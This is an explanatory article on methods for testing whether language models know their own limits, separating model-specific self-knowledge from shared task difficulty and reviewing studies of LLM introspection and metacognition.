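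The other claim was that models could report when researchers had altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added a look-alike condition, in which they left the activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could detect the internal changes, but they also reported an internal change in some look-alike cases. Even when the researchers offered "altered prompt" as a separate reply, the models couldn't reliably distinguish altered prompts from altered activity. They may have been detecting that something was unusual without being able to identify its source.

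Singh and colleagues propose two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which means the model's report depends on something in its internal states that can't be recovered from the input alone. They consider this necessary but not sufficient, since everything a model does uses its internal states. A model uses them to label a film review as positive, for example, and nobody calls that introspection. The second condition is a second-order process, a computation about another of the model's computations. Establishing this would require evidence about the model's internal workings, because behaviour alone can't show that the two computations are separate.

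The first condition needs a practical interpretation when applied to predictions of failure. A model's answer follows from the question, its fixed weights and some randomness, so an exact copy could forecast the model's success without any introspection by the original. A tester can establish whether the model's predictions are better than those of simpler programs that see only the question. If the aim is only reliable predictions, testers can leave the second condition unresolved, like the similar question about animals.

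### Checklist for a matched control

- **Surface cues.** Can length, number size, wording or any other visible feature separate the easy twins from the hard ones? Each feature should have an AUROC near 0.5, and a classifier trained on one kind of twin shouldn't be able to sort another kind.
- **Measured difficulty.** Did the model being tested pass the easy twins more often, with the same prompt, settings and answer format that the final test uses?
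- **Fresh attempts.** Did the tester measure that gap with different attempts from the ones used to choose the pairs?
- **Room to succeed.** What would a model with perfect knowledge of the pass rates score? If the answer is close to 0.5, a poor score means little.
- **Solvable problems.** Does every item have a correct answer? If some don't, can the model say "flawed" and "too hard" separately?
- **Reverse controls.** When only the surface changes and the pass rate stays the same, do the predictions stay the same too?
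- **Separate predictions.** Did the model see each twin in its own conversation, and predict before solving it?
- **Variety.** Does the result hold for several kinds of twin? Two hundred pairs from one template may all depend on the same word.

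## Separating a model's knowledge of itself from knowledge of what is hard for all models

A model that passes every check for surface cues may still have no knowledge specific to itself, only knowledge of what is hard for language models in general. In this invented example, two models predict where they will start to fail on two kinds of problem.

| | Multiplication | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
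| Model A starts to fail at | 5 digits | 14 variables |
| Model B starts to fail at | 9 digits | 8 variables |
| Model A predicts | 6 digits | 13 variables |
| Model B predicts | 6 digits | 13 variables |

Models A and B made the same predictions about their own performance, which were accurate for Model A but badly wrong for Model B. Both models may hold the same general belief about language models, which happens to fit Model A. A tester who examined only Model A would miss this possibility and conclude that it knows its limits well.

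Shared difficulty is the part of a task's difficulty that is common to all models. A model has model-specific knowledge if its predictions contain information about its own successes beyond what shared difficulty explains. To test for this knowledge, the tester also needs results or predictions from other models.

### Comparisons with other models

A tester can check whether a model's predictions about itself fit its results better than three alternatives do. The first is the average success rate of other models on each task. The second is what other models predicted about themselves. The third is the model's own answers when the question asks about AI models in general instead of "you". If the model's predictions about itself fit its results no better than its answers about AI in general, this comparison gives no evidence that it knows anything specific to itself.

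Other models' average results are hard to beat as a predictor of a model's success, because they are measurements and the model's own predictions are only estimates. A model could know something about itself and still predict its success less accurately than that average does. The tester therefore also needs to check whether the average and the model's predictions together are more accurate than the average alone.

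### The partial correlation, step by step

Kim and Moon (2026) check this in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* with a partial correlation, which measures how two things are related after removing what a third explains. They studied models that answer questions about images. This table gives their figures for GLM-4.6V-Flash, a typical model with public weights. Accuracies and predictions are percentages, and residuals are in percentage points.

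| Kind of task | Other models' average | Model's accuracy | Model's prediction | Residual of accuracy | Residual of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding small details in large images | 66 | 76 | 82 | +8 | −4 |
| Reading text | 72 | 81 | 98 | +6 | +13 |
| Counting | 71 | 77 | 87 | +3 | +1 |
| 3D distance | 80 | 87 | 80 | +2 | −4 |
| Relative depth | 84 | 89 | 82 | 0 | −1 |
| Reasoning over charts | 73 | 76 | 85 | −1 | 0 |
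| Expert-level questions | 58 | 57 | 88 | −2 | +1 |
| Reading values from charts | 69 | 69 | 88 | −3 | +3 |
| Recognising attributes | 76 | 76 | 83 | −4 | −1 |
| Spatial relations | 86 | 88 | 80 | −4 | −3 |
| Visual mathematics | 57 | 52 | 82 | −5 | −6 |

The calculation has four steps.

1. For each kind of task, average the accuracy of the other models.
2. Fit the straight line that best predicts the model's accuracy from that average. Here it is roughly 75.3 + 1.19 × (average − 72). For finding small details, the line gives 68%. The model scored 76%, so its residual is +8.
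3. Fit a line to the model's predictions in the same way. Here it is roughly 85 − 0.16 × (average − 72). For finding small details, the line gives 86%. The model predicted 82%, so this residual is −4.
4. Correlate the two columns of residuals.

The result is +0.33. It would be 1 if the model's predictions rose and fell exactly with its particular strengths, and 0 if the model predicted the same accuracy for everything or if its predictions followed only the other models' average.

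A positive partial correlation doesn't mean the predictions are useful. The ordinary correlation between this model's predictions and its accuracy is about −0.15, partly because the model predicted slightly worse performance on tasks that are easier for other models. The partial correlation doesn't count that mistake.

With only 11 kinds of task, a single one can also determine the result. GLM-4.6V-Flash reads text better than the other models' average would suggest, and it predicted a very high score on that task. Without that task, the partial correlation would be close to zero. Kim and Moon therefore average the correlation over many models. They also recalculate it using the predictions that other models made about themselves. If every model predicts that it will read text well, this raises both correlations, so only the difference between them can be evidence of model-specific knowledge.

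Subtracting the other models' average from both the predictions and the accuracies, then correlating the differences, seems simpler but can create a correlation by itself, because both differences contain the same average. In two cases that Kim and Moon checked, predicting the same accuracy for every kind of task scored +0.18 and +0.34 with this method.

### Earlier tests of self-prediction

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared models in this way to test for introspection. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether its reply to a given prompt would be an even number. They then trained GPT-4o on the same kind and number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new datasets, Llama predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17%, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Before training,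 the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training did not help on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

Under their definition, a model knows a fact by introspection only if a stronger model with the same training data would not report that fact. They give the example "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the model's training included a lot of negative feedback on multiplication, knowing this wouldn't count as introspection, because another model could draw the same conclusion from the feedback.

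Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model may predict itself best in this comparison without any special access, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. They tested 21 models with public weights, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. In one experiment, they asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and compared its reply with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the two sentences.

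If models had special access to their own probabilities, their replies should have matched those probabilities better than they matched a near-twin's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, either in the grammar experiment or in a second one on predicting the next word. The correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the models to predict themselves, and they acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better.

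Neither study asked models whether they would succeed at a task. Three studies from 2026 did, at least in part.

### One scale of difficulty for 20 models

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. The questions covered factual and general knowledge, legal contracts, two levels of competition mathematics, and scientific programming. The factual questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with the passages removed so that the models had to answer from memory.

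Each model replied yes or no. Some models say yes much more readily than others, so two models can agree about which questions are harder and still give different replies. To allow for this, Moran and Whiting assumed that each model has an underlying level of confidence and says yes when that level exceeds a threshold. They estimated how closely these levels agreed between models, then calculated how much of the variation a single scale of difficulty could explain.

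A single scale explained about 55% of the variation on SQuAD and 48% on the general-knowledge questions. There, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in their threshold for answering yes rather than no. The evidence for a single scale is weaker on the legal questions, where the first scale explained 36% of the variation and a second explained 31%. Moran and Whiting argue that the 31% figure is inflated by models that almost always give the same reply.

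They then compared this scale with a similar one built from the models' actual results. On SQuAD, the correlation was 0.59 over all questions but 0.23 on contested questions, where between 10% and 90% of the models said yes and between 10% and 90% answered correctly. On the harder mathematics benchmark, it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. The models' shared beliefs therefore identified questions that almost every model gets right or wrong, but revealed little about the rest.

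Some of this fall would happen anyway, because removing the easiest and hardest questions weakens most correlations, just as it lowers an AUROC. Both scales also pool all 20 models, so the fall shows that the models' common idea of difficulty is crude, but not whether any one model knows its own strengths.

To test that, Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. If one model predicts that it can answer a question and the other predicts that it can't, the first should do better on that question. The average score on SQuAD was only 0.037, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Even this small effect disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy. A better model that predicts success more often will tend to come out ahead in such comparisons, even if it can't identify which questions suit it.

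#### The exception in mathematics

On the easier mathematics benchmark, the average score was higher, at 0.072, and the effect persisted among models with similar accuracy. It came from pairs that combined a reasoning model with one that had no special reasoning training, which had a median score of 0.129. Pairs of the same type showed no significant effect.

The prompt had asked for a brief explanation before the yes or no, and many reasoning models had used it to solve the problem. Moran and Whiting detected this inline solving with a simple program that looked for five signs:

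- phrases such as "therefore" or "we get"
- mathematical notation
- words such as "substitute" or "simplify"
- numbered steps
- a length of more than 120 words.

The program flagged a reply if it showed at least three of them. The researchers had no labelled examples to test the program against, though they checked a sample by hand. Inline solving is a plausible explanation for the exception, since a model that has just tried a problem has good evidence about whether it can solve it. Repeating the experiment with reasoning switched off and no room for an explanation would test this directly.

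#### Asking the other models instead

For seven combinations of model and benchmark, Moran and Whiting asked a model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes replies to predict its success. They compared this with the average of all the models' single replies. The average predicted success better in six of the seven cases. For GPT-4o on the easier mathematics benchmark, the average had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o's own replies.

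Asking all 20 models is a better way to predict whether GPT-4o will solve a problem than asking GPT-4o 20 times. GPT-4o could still have some knowledge of itself, because averaging across models cancels many of their individual errors.

### How much there is to know

A model can have model-specific knowledge only if its results differ from those of other models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) estimated how much results differ between models in nine evaluations. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. Eight of the evaluations measured behaviour, such as giving in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. The ninth, Capability, measured accuracy on MMLU exam questions in different subjects.

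Their formula is

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's results and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the results. For example, if r is 0.83 and c is 0.85, the share is about 0.05.

The model-specific share was only about 0.04 for Capability. Predictions based only on shared difficulty could therefore reach √0.96, or 98%, of the highest possible correlation. Finding no model-specific knowledge there means very little, because there was almost no model-specific difficulty to predict.

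The next table gives the correlation between different kinds of prediction and the models' measured results.

| Source of the prediction | Capability | Average of all evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees a description and predicts its own results | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Model sees a description and predicts those of AI in general | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Model sees the exact questions and predicts its own results | 0.43 | 0.24 |
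| Model sees the exact questions and predicts those of AI in general | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured results | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The small model-specific share can't explain the models' poor results in the Capability column. Predicting only the difficulty shared across models would have given a correlation of at least 0.83, but the models reached only 0.06 from a description and 0.43 from the questions themselves. They were poor at predicting which subjects are hard for models in general.

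Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions from the exact questions with every model's results. The predictions correlated almost as well with other models' results (0.25) as with the model's own (0.27), so they gave little sign of knowledge specific to that model. When asked about "you" instead of AI in general, though, the models predicted higher accuracy and lower rates of harmful behaviour.

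A null result should be more informative where models differ more. In evaluations where a customer presses an airline's customer-service agent to break company policy, the models differed a lot, with a model-specific share of about 0.97. But these evaluations were poorly suited to measuring whether a model could predict those differences, because each correlation was based on only seven conditions and the models saw only the opening of a long conversation when they made their predictions.

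### Strengths and weaknesses on visual tasks

Kim and Moon's visual tasks come closer to what such a test needs. They tested 27 models with public weights and six proprietary ones on 12,855 questions. Among the open models, 44% of the variation in accuracy came from some kinds of task being harder than others, and 36% from some models being better overall. The remaining 20% came from strengths and weaknesses particular to each model, and little of it was noise. If we exclude the variation from some models being better overall, nearly a third of the rest was particular to each model.

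Before a model answered any of these questions, the researchers described one kind of task to it, showed it two examples with their images, and asked how many of 100 new questions it would get right. They repeated this with three wordings and averaged the replies.

The open models predicted an average accuracy of 84% but reached 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% and scored 87%, but its average was close because its errors on different kinds of task cancelled out. For example, it predicted that it would do worst at finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%.

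Kim and Moon then checked whether the predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy, with chance at 50%. The open models' predictions scored 52%, while predictions based on the other models' average accuracy scored 94%. Asking a model directly which kind it would do better on scored only 42%, and 67% of all replies named the kind shown first in the prompt.

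The 52% depended on the examples in the prompt. Other sets of examples gave between 58% and 68%, which is better than chance but far below 94%. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model to do better than the open models' average, scoring 85% against 70%, and its score fell to 49% when it was asked directly.

The models did slightly better when asked about "a typical vision-language model" instead of themselves, picking the kind of task that was harder for them in 59% of cases. They seem to know a little about what is hard for models in general but fail to apply it when asked about themselves.

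The partial correlation between a model's own predictions and its accuracy averaged +0.12 over the open models. With other models' predictions instead, it was −0.01. The 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to +0.26. The models may therefore have had some knowledge of their particular weaknesses, but the data are not enough to establish this.

These results come from models with reasoning switched off. When Kim and Moon switched it on for two open models, the share of correct pairs rose from 21% to 56% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 64% to 78% for Gemma-4-31B. Both models also became less overconfident, but two models are too few to show what reasoning does in general.

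#### More objects and worse images

Kim and Moon also varied difficulty within a single kind of task. For counting, they raised the number of objects in six steps, from 1–3 to 21–50. For tasks such as reading text, they lowered the resolution in steps, down to 1/32 of the original height and width, or added blur, noise, compression or grey rectangles that hid part of the image. At each level, the model saw three example questions and predicted its accuracy.

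Every open model underestimated how much its accuracy would fall as the number of objects rose. Of the 27 models, 22 predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21–50 objects as for 1–3. With blurred or partly hidden images, most models overestimated the drop. They often predicted that accuracy would fall to zero, although guessing alone gets some multiple-choice questions right.

In every condition, the other models' average fall in accuracy predicted nearly every open model's fall better than the model itself did. On blur, noise, compression and hidden images, the open models' predictions were 15 points less accurate than that average, while those of two proprietary models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were only 2 and 3 points less accurate. On counting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted its own fall much better than the average did. The average was misleading there because Claude Sonnet 5.5's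 accuracy fell far less than the open models' did.

#### What a record of past answers adds

Some of these errors might come from a lack of feedback. Kim and Moon gave the open models a record of 15 earlier answers to each kind of task, marked right or wrong. This reduced the average error of the models' predictions from 22 points to 12, while the same answers without the marks reduced it only to 19. Using the share of right answers in the record as the prediction would have given an error of 9 points. When Kim and Moon told a model that another model's record was its own, its predictions moved towards that record too. The useful information was in the marks, which any reader could have used.

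### Information in the answer probabilities

A model may have information about its weaknesses that its stated predictions don't reflect. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each token of its reply. Kim and Moon let each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to its own replies.

| Measure, averaged over 26 open models | Partial correlation with accuracy |
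|---|---|
| Accuracy predicted in advance | +0.12 |
| Confidence stated after each answer | +0.13 |
| Answer probability, five questions of each kind | +0.26 |
| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 |
| Other models' answer probabilities | −0.01 |

The answer probability scored above zero for 23 of the 26 open models and higher than the stated prediction for 17 of them. Other models' answer probabilities did not predict these particular weaknesses, so the signal can't simply be a property of the questions. The gap between answer probability and stated prediction was larger in the two proprietary models whose probabilities are available. Across all questions, GPT-6 Luna's answer probabilities scored +0.78 and its stated predictions −0.03, while GPT-6.1 Terra's scored +0.49 and −0.45.

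The model has to answer some questions before these probabilities are available, so they are not advance predictions. Kim and Moon looked for the same information in three models' internal activity before the models answered, and found none that was specific to the individual model. They had few kinds of task to learn from, so they could have missed a weak signal.

Moran and Whiting found unused information in text as well. They trained a simple program on features of the question and of the model's explanation for its yes-or-no answer, such as the number of hedging words. On three of the six benchmarks, the program predicted success better than the model's own repeated replies did. On the legal questions, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for Gemini Flash. Features of the question alone gave 0.66, so they account for part of that advantage. Unlike the model, the program had also learned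 from examples of the model's successes and failures.

### Does shared difficulty count as metacognition?

Moran and Whiting look for "individuated metacognition", meaning a model's ability to judge its own chances on a particular question without attempting it. The judgment must be specific to that model, so knowing what is hard for every model does not qualify. Kim and Moon propose a lower standard alongside the strict one and describe knowledge of shared difficulty as "already useful".

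Research in human psychology gives some support to the lower standard. In 1997, the psychologist Asher Koriat argued that people judge how well they have learned something by inferring it from cues, rather than by reading the strength of their memories directly. Some cues come from the material, such as how closely two words in a pair are related. Others come from the conditions of study, such as how often the pair appeared, or from the person's own experience, such as how easily an answer comes to mind.

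Someone who says they couldn't multiply two nine-digit numbers in their head is relying on what they know about people in general, but most of us would still call that knowing one's limits. If people's judgements count as metacognition when they rest on such cues, it seems too strict to exclude a model's judgements for resting on them.

Koriat's account also gives a reason to keep the distinction. Anyone can see how closely two words are related, but how easily an answer comes to mind depends on the person. Shared difficulty resembles the relatedness of the words, while a model's answer probability resembles the ease of recall. The results so far suggest that models make little use of cues like answer probability when they state their predictions.

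The source of the knowledge may not matter for deciding when to hand off a task. Kim and Moon simulated a model that passes whole kinds of task to a perfect helper, starting with the kind it expects to do worst on. On their scale, a random order scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1. The open models' own predictions scored 0.02, and the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84. Answer probability scored only 0.22, even though it contained more information about each model's particular weaknesses. When other models' results for a task are available, it therefore makes sense to use them before asking the model.

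The source does matter when choosing between two models of similar overall ability. Knowing that satisfiability problems are hard for models in general doesn't help a company decide whether to give one to Model A or Model B. Systems that send each question to the most confident model need model-specific knowledge, and Moran and Whiting found almost none.

Accurate model-specific predictions are not enough to show introspection. A model could make them because its training data included reports of its own weaknesses, which Binder and colleagues would not count as introspection. Researchers disagree about how much introspection current models have. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways, although this ability did not transfer easily between models or tasks. *Does It Make Sense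 to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) is more cautious about models trained to predict whether they know an answer. It treats their success as a sign of some metacognition, which it calls "closely related to introspection" rather than the same thing.

### Choosing tasks on which models differ

Within one graded family, longer problems are harder for almost every model, so models can differ mainly in the length at which they start to fail. To detect model-specific knowledge, a tester should use several families and choose models that start to fail at different lengths.

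Models A and B from the invented example are a good choice because they fail on different problems. Model A fails at seven-digit multiplication, where Model B succeeds, and Model B fails at eleven-variable satisfiability, where Model A succeeds. The same predictions therefore can't be right for both. If each model can predict its own results, Model A will predict failure on the multiplication problems and success on the satisfiability problems, and Model B will predict the reverse.

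Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, show how much the choice of questions can matter. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity as it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained others to predict the same model's success from another model's activity. Pairs of the three models in the study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Across all questions, classifiers using a model's own activity usually predicted its success no better than those using another model's.

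Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same classifiers only on questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activity now had a consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none in mathematics. This comparison favours the model's own activity, because each model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so any sign of the other model's success leads to the wrong prediction. This makes the size of the advantage hard to interpret. But the advantage appeared only on factual questions, which suggests that a real difference was obscured in the full set of questions.

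The differences between models also have to be stable, so the tester should again use one set of attempts to choose the problems and another to score the predictions. Kim and Moon made a similar check before comparing task types in pairs, keeping only the seven types on which a model's relative strengths were consistent across different source benchmarks.

It is fairest to compare models with similar overall accuracy, because a stronger model can otherwise appear to know its strengths just by predicting success more often. The tester should also report how much of the variation in results is model-specific. A failure to find self-knowledge is almost uninformative when that share is 4%, as in the Capability evaluation. It is more informative when the share is closer to a third, as in the visual tasks, because the test then has a real chance of detecting self-knowledge.

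## Changing what the model can do while the questions stay the same

Models A and B start to fail at different points, but two real models may also differ in size, training data and readiness to claim success. A cleaner comparison uses one model before and after a change. The tester measures the model's pass rates and predictions, makes it better or worse at some of the questions, and measures both again on the same questions. A model that predicts its success only from the question will make the same predictions both times.

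The tester can weaken the model by compressing it, cutting its reasoning short, or taking away a tool or source, and can strengthen it by training it on a new skill. In an invented example, training three models on six-digit multiplication raises their pass rate on those problems from 20% to 90% but doesn't change their pass rate on satisfiability problems.

| | Multiplication, before and after | Satisfiability, before and after |
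|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of all three models | 20%, 90% | 50%, 50% |
| Model C predicts | 40%, 42% | 50%, 50% |
| Model D predicts | 40%, 80% | 50%, 52% |
| Model E predicts | 40%, 75% | 50%, 85% |

Model C's predictions barely changed, so they were probably based on the question or on general beliefs about language models. Model D's predictions rose where its ability rose. Model E's predictions rose on everything, and without the satisfiability problems in the test, it would have looked almost as good as Model D.

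### Changes the model can and cannot detect

If the tester tells the model that it has lost its calculator, the model can lower its prediction just because it was told about a loss. If the tester removes the calculator secretly, the model cannot know, so a prediction that stays high is not evidence of poor self-knowledge. The same is true of a hidden cap on reasoning.

When the tester tells the model what has changed, it helps to include an irrelevant change as a decoy. The tester could announce that the model has lost its calculator in one condition and its dictionary in another, then check that the model's predicted accuracy on multiplication falls only in the first. A model could still pass this test just by knowing what calculators are for.

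Compression and training don't change the prompt, so they are better tests of whether a model has an internal sign of its ability. But the same weights produce both the answers and the predictions, so the change may damage both. If the predictions also get worse on tasks where the pass rate stayed the same, the change has probably harmed the model's ability to predict.

Another check is to compare each version's predictions with both versions' results. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reports this comparison for two models with identical designs but different training data. Each model was trained to estimate the chance that it knew the answer to a trivia question, and the comparison used only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The first model's estimates averaged 46% on the questions it got right and 41% on the questions it got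 wrong. The second model's averages were 48% and 41%. The estimates did follow each model's own knowledge, but gaps of 5 and 7 points are small when the two models' results differed on every question.

### Adding and removing evidence

In the same study, researchers asked a model with 52 billion parameters which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it estimated an 18% chance of answering correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when they put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The model had been trained to make these estimates using only questions without sources.

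A longer prompt or the mere presence of an article could have caused this rise, so the researchers' tests with hints are more informative. They gave the model school mathematics problems with good hints taken from correct solutions, bad hints taken from its own failed attempts, or irrelevant hints taken from other problems. The bad hints partly fooled the model, but they raised its estimates less than the good hints did. The irrelevant hints lowered its estimates. The model was therefore responding to what the hints contained. A tester would find out whether it responded by the right amount by comparing the change in its estimates with the change in its pass rate for each kind of hint.

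Giving a model less evidence doesn't always make it less able to answer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cut the number of video frames a model saw from 18 to 6, and the model's confidence changed by less than 6%. The paper interprets this as overconfidence, but it also reports that the error rate at a fixed confidence threshold stayed similar. Six frames may have been enough for most of the questions, in which case the model's high confidence was justified.

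### The source of a model's competence

*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares several ways of changing what a model can do. The researchers weakened models in four separate ways: using smaller versions, degrading part of what the models remembered, cutting their reasoning short, and compressing them. In a fifth condition, the models answered from supplied evidence.

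The paper reports that, within narrow ranges of damage, models lost much of their ability but stayed highly confident. A tester who compares only an intact model with a badly damaged one could miss such a range, so it is better to apply the change in several steps.

Models with similar accuracy could also differ greatly in overconfidence, depending on where their ability came from. Such a difference is stronger evidence than overconfidence in a weakened model alone, which could occur if the model always predicted about 80%. If every model did that, equally accurate models would be equally overconfident, so a difference between them means that their average confidence differs.

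Partial or outdated memory caused much more overconfidence than either complete ignorance or answering from evidence. Koriat's account of human judgement suggests this may be because a half-remembered fact can still bring an answer to mind easily, while a completely unknown one brings nothing. The finding also fits Llama 3.3 70B's claims to know economic facts from dates well after the point where its accuracy dropped to chance.

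*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) describes a similar effect on problems with several correct solutions. Models that reasoned briefly stayed highly confident while the share of solutions they found dropped sharply. Longer reasoning made their final confidence more cautious. The models gave these ratings at the end of the attempt, so the ratings show less about whether a model could have predicted the effect of a short reasoning budget.

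### Compression can distort the score

Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer digits. Mild compression usually reduces accuracy only slightly, so a tester may need to compress the model heavily to move the boundary between questions it can and can't answer at all.

Changing a model's abilities can also change its scores in misleading ways. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama 3 8B the same 3,000 trivia questions with its weights stored at 16 bits each and at about 5 bits each. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer.

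| Subject | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, about 5 bits | Ratio of meta-d′ to d′, 16 bits | Ratio, about 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

Arts went from the best-monitored subject to the worst when measured by the ratio, but the order of the subjects did not change when measured by AUROC. Cacioli traces the difference to d′, which compression raised in some subjects and lowered in others. Some d′ values were below 0.5, and dividing by values that small makes the ratio unstable. Cacioli argues elsewhere against using this ratio for open-ended questions at all. A tester who relied on the ratio here would have reported a large change in self-knowledge that AUROC doesn't support.

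The ratio had already misled Cacioli in his experiment. Science was the compressed model's weakest subject by the ratio, so he trained the model to separate right from wrong science answers more clearly. He then tested the trained model at 16 bits, where science was already one of the strongest subjects by the ratio, and found no improvement.

### Teaching the model new facts

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, moved the boundary of what models could answer in the other direction by training seven models on factual questions. Before and after training, they asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its prediction.

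Accuracy rose in all seven models, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but AUROC fell in six of them. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while its AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The other five drops were below 0.05. When the researchers then trained the models to judge their updated knowledge, AUROC rose above its original level in every model, and most of the accuracy gain remained.

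A lower AUROC doesn't prove that the predictions stayed the same, because training also changed which questions the models answered correctly. Fu and colleagues therefore counted the two kinds of prediction error separately. After training, some models more often predicted failure on questions they got right, as expected if their predictions hadn't kept up with their abilities. The larger Qwen models instead more often predicted success on questions they got wrong.

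A second experiment with Qwen2.5-7B included questions that the training had left out. Accuracy rose from 68% to 87% on the questions the model had been trained on but fell from 67% to 55% on the others. AUROC dropped to 0.46 on the trained questions and 0.52 on the others. Training on new facts can thus make a model better at some questions and worse at others, so the tester has to measure every set of questions again.

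### Early attempts to train the prediction

If a model's predictions of its own success don't change with its ability, researchers can train it to predict more accurately. They then need to find out whether it has learned something about itself or only the average success rate for each kind of question.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) built 21 kinds of arithmetic task, most with several difficulty levels set by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. GPT-3 answered each question before stating its confidence, so its confidence statements were not advance predictions. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each labelled with the model's measured accuracy at that difficulty level.

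They then tested it on two new sets of tasks, one mainly of multiplication and division and the other of questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks but 65% on the questions with several right answers, so its confidence needed to rise. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) from two comparisons in the paper.

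| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, first comparison | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Same confidence for every question | 0.341 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3, second comparison | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| Digits, operation and number format | 0.297 | 0.177 |

The constant was the value that worked best in training. GPT-3 clearly beat it on questions with several answers but not on multiplication and division. Against the simple program, which saw only digits, operation and format, GPT-3 clearly won on multiplication and division but led by only 0.007 on questions with several answers. That lead is much smaller than the difference between GPT-3's own two scores on those questions. The program was at a disadvantage on multiplication because its training data contained none, so it could not learn how hard that operation is.

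Lin and colleagues conclude that simple heuristics can't fully explain the results, which is reasonable for the heuristics they tried. They also find that 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training. They take this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had some information about its likely errors and mainly learned to express it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* starts from the same hypothesis for Llama 3.1 8B.

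Kadavath and colleagues trained each model to predict, before answering a question, how often it would be right. For each question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the share that were right as the training target. This table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

| Tested on | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
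| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Filling in a missing word | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training only on trivia, the model's predictions were better than chance on everything else, but training on the tasks themselves helped a lot. The high score on arithmetic is probably due in part to its wide range of difficulty. The model's ranking of questions by its chance of success transferred better than the probabilities themselves. On arithmetic, the Brier score was 0.194 after training on trivia and 0.042 after training on all four kinds of task. On school mathematics, which neither training set included, the model was underconfident after training on trivia and overconfident after the broader training.

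### Held-out items and held-out levels

Suppose a researcher trains a model to predict its success on four- and five-digit multiplication, then tests it on held-out problems of the same lengths. The model can predict well by remembering that it solves about 95% of four-digit problems and 68% of five-digit ones, so good predictions show that it has learned its success rate at each length.

A held-out level is a difficulty level for which the model received no results in training. The model can't recall its pass rate at that level, but it may still be able to estimate it from neighbouring levels. The next table shows estimates based on straight lines through some of the pass rates from the earlier invented example.

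| Digits | Measured pass rate | Line through 4 and 7 digits | Line through 2, 3 and 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.5% | 64% | 93% |
| 6 | 22.5% | 33% | 91% |
| 7 | 2.5% | used for the line | 88% |

A straight line predicts held-out levels between the trained ones fairly well without any self-knowledge, but it misses the boundary completely when the held-out levels lie beyond the trained ones. A model that had seen results only up to four digits would therefore need other information to correctly predict failure at six. That information might come from an internal sign of difficulty, or from having read that language models are bad at long multiplication. Moving the boundary while keeping the questions fixed can help distinguish these two explanations.

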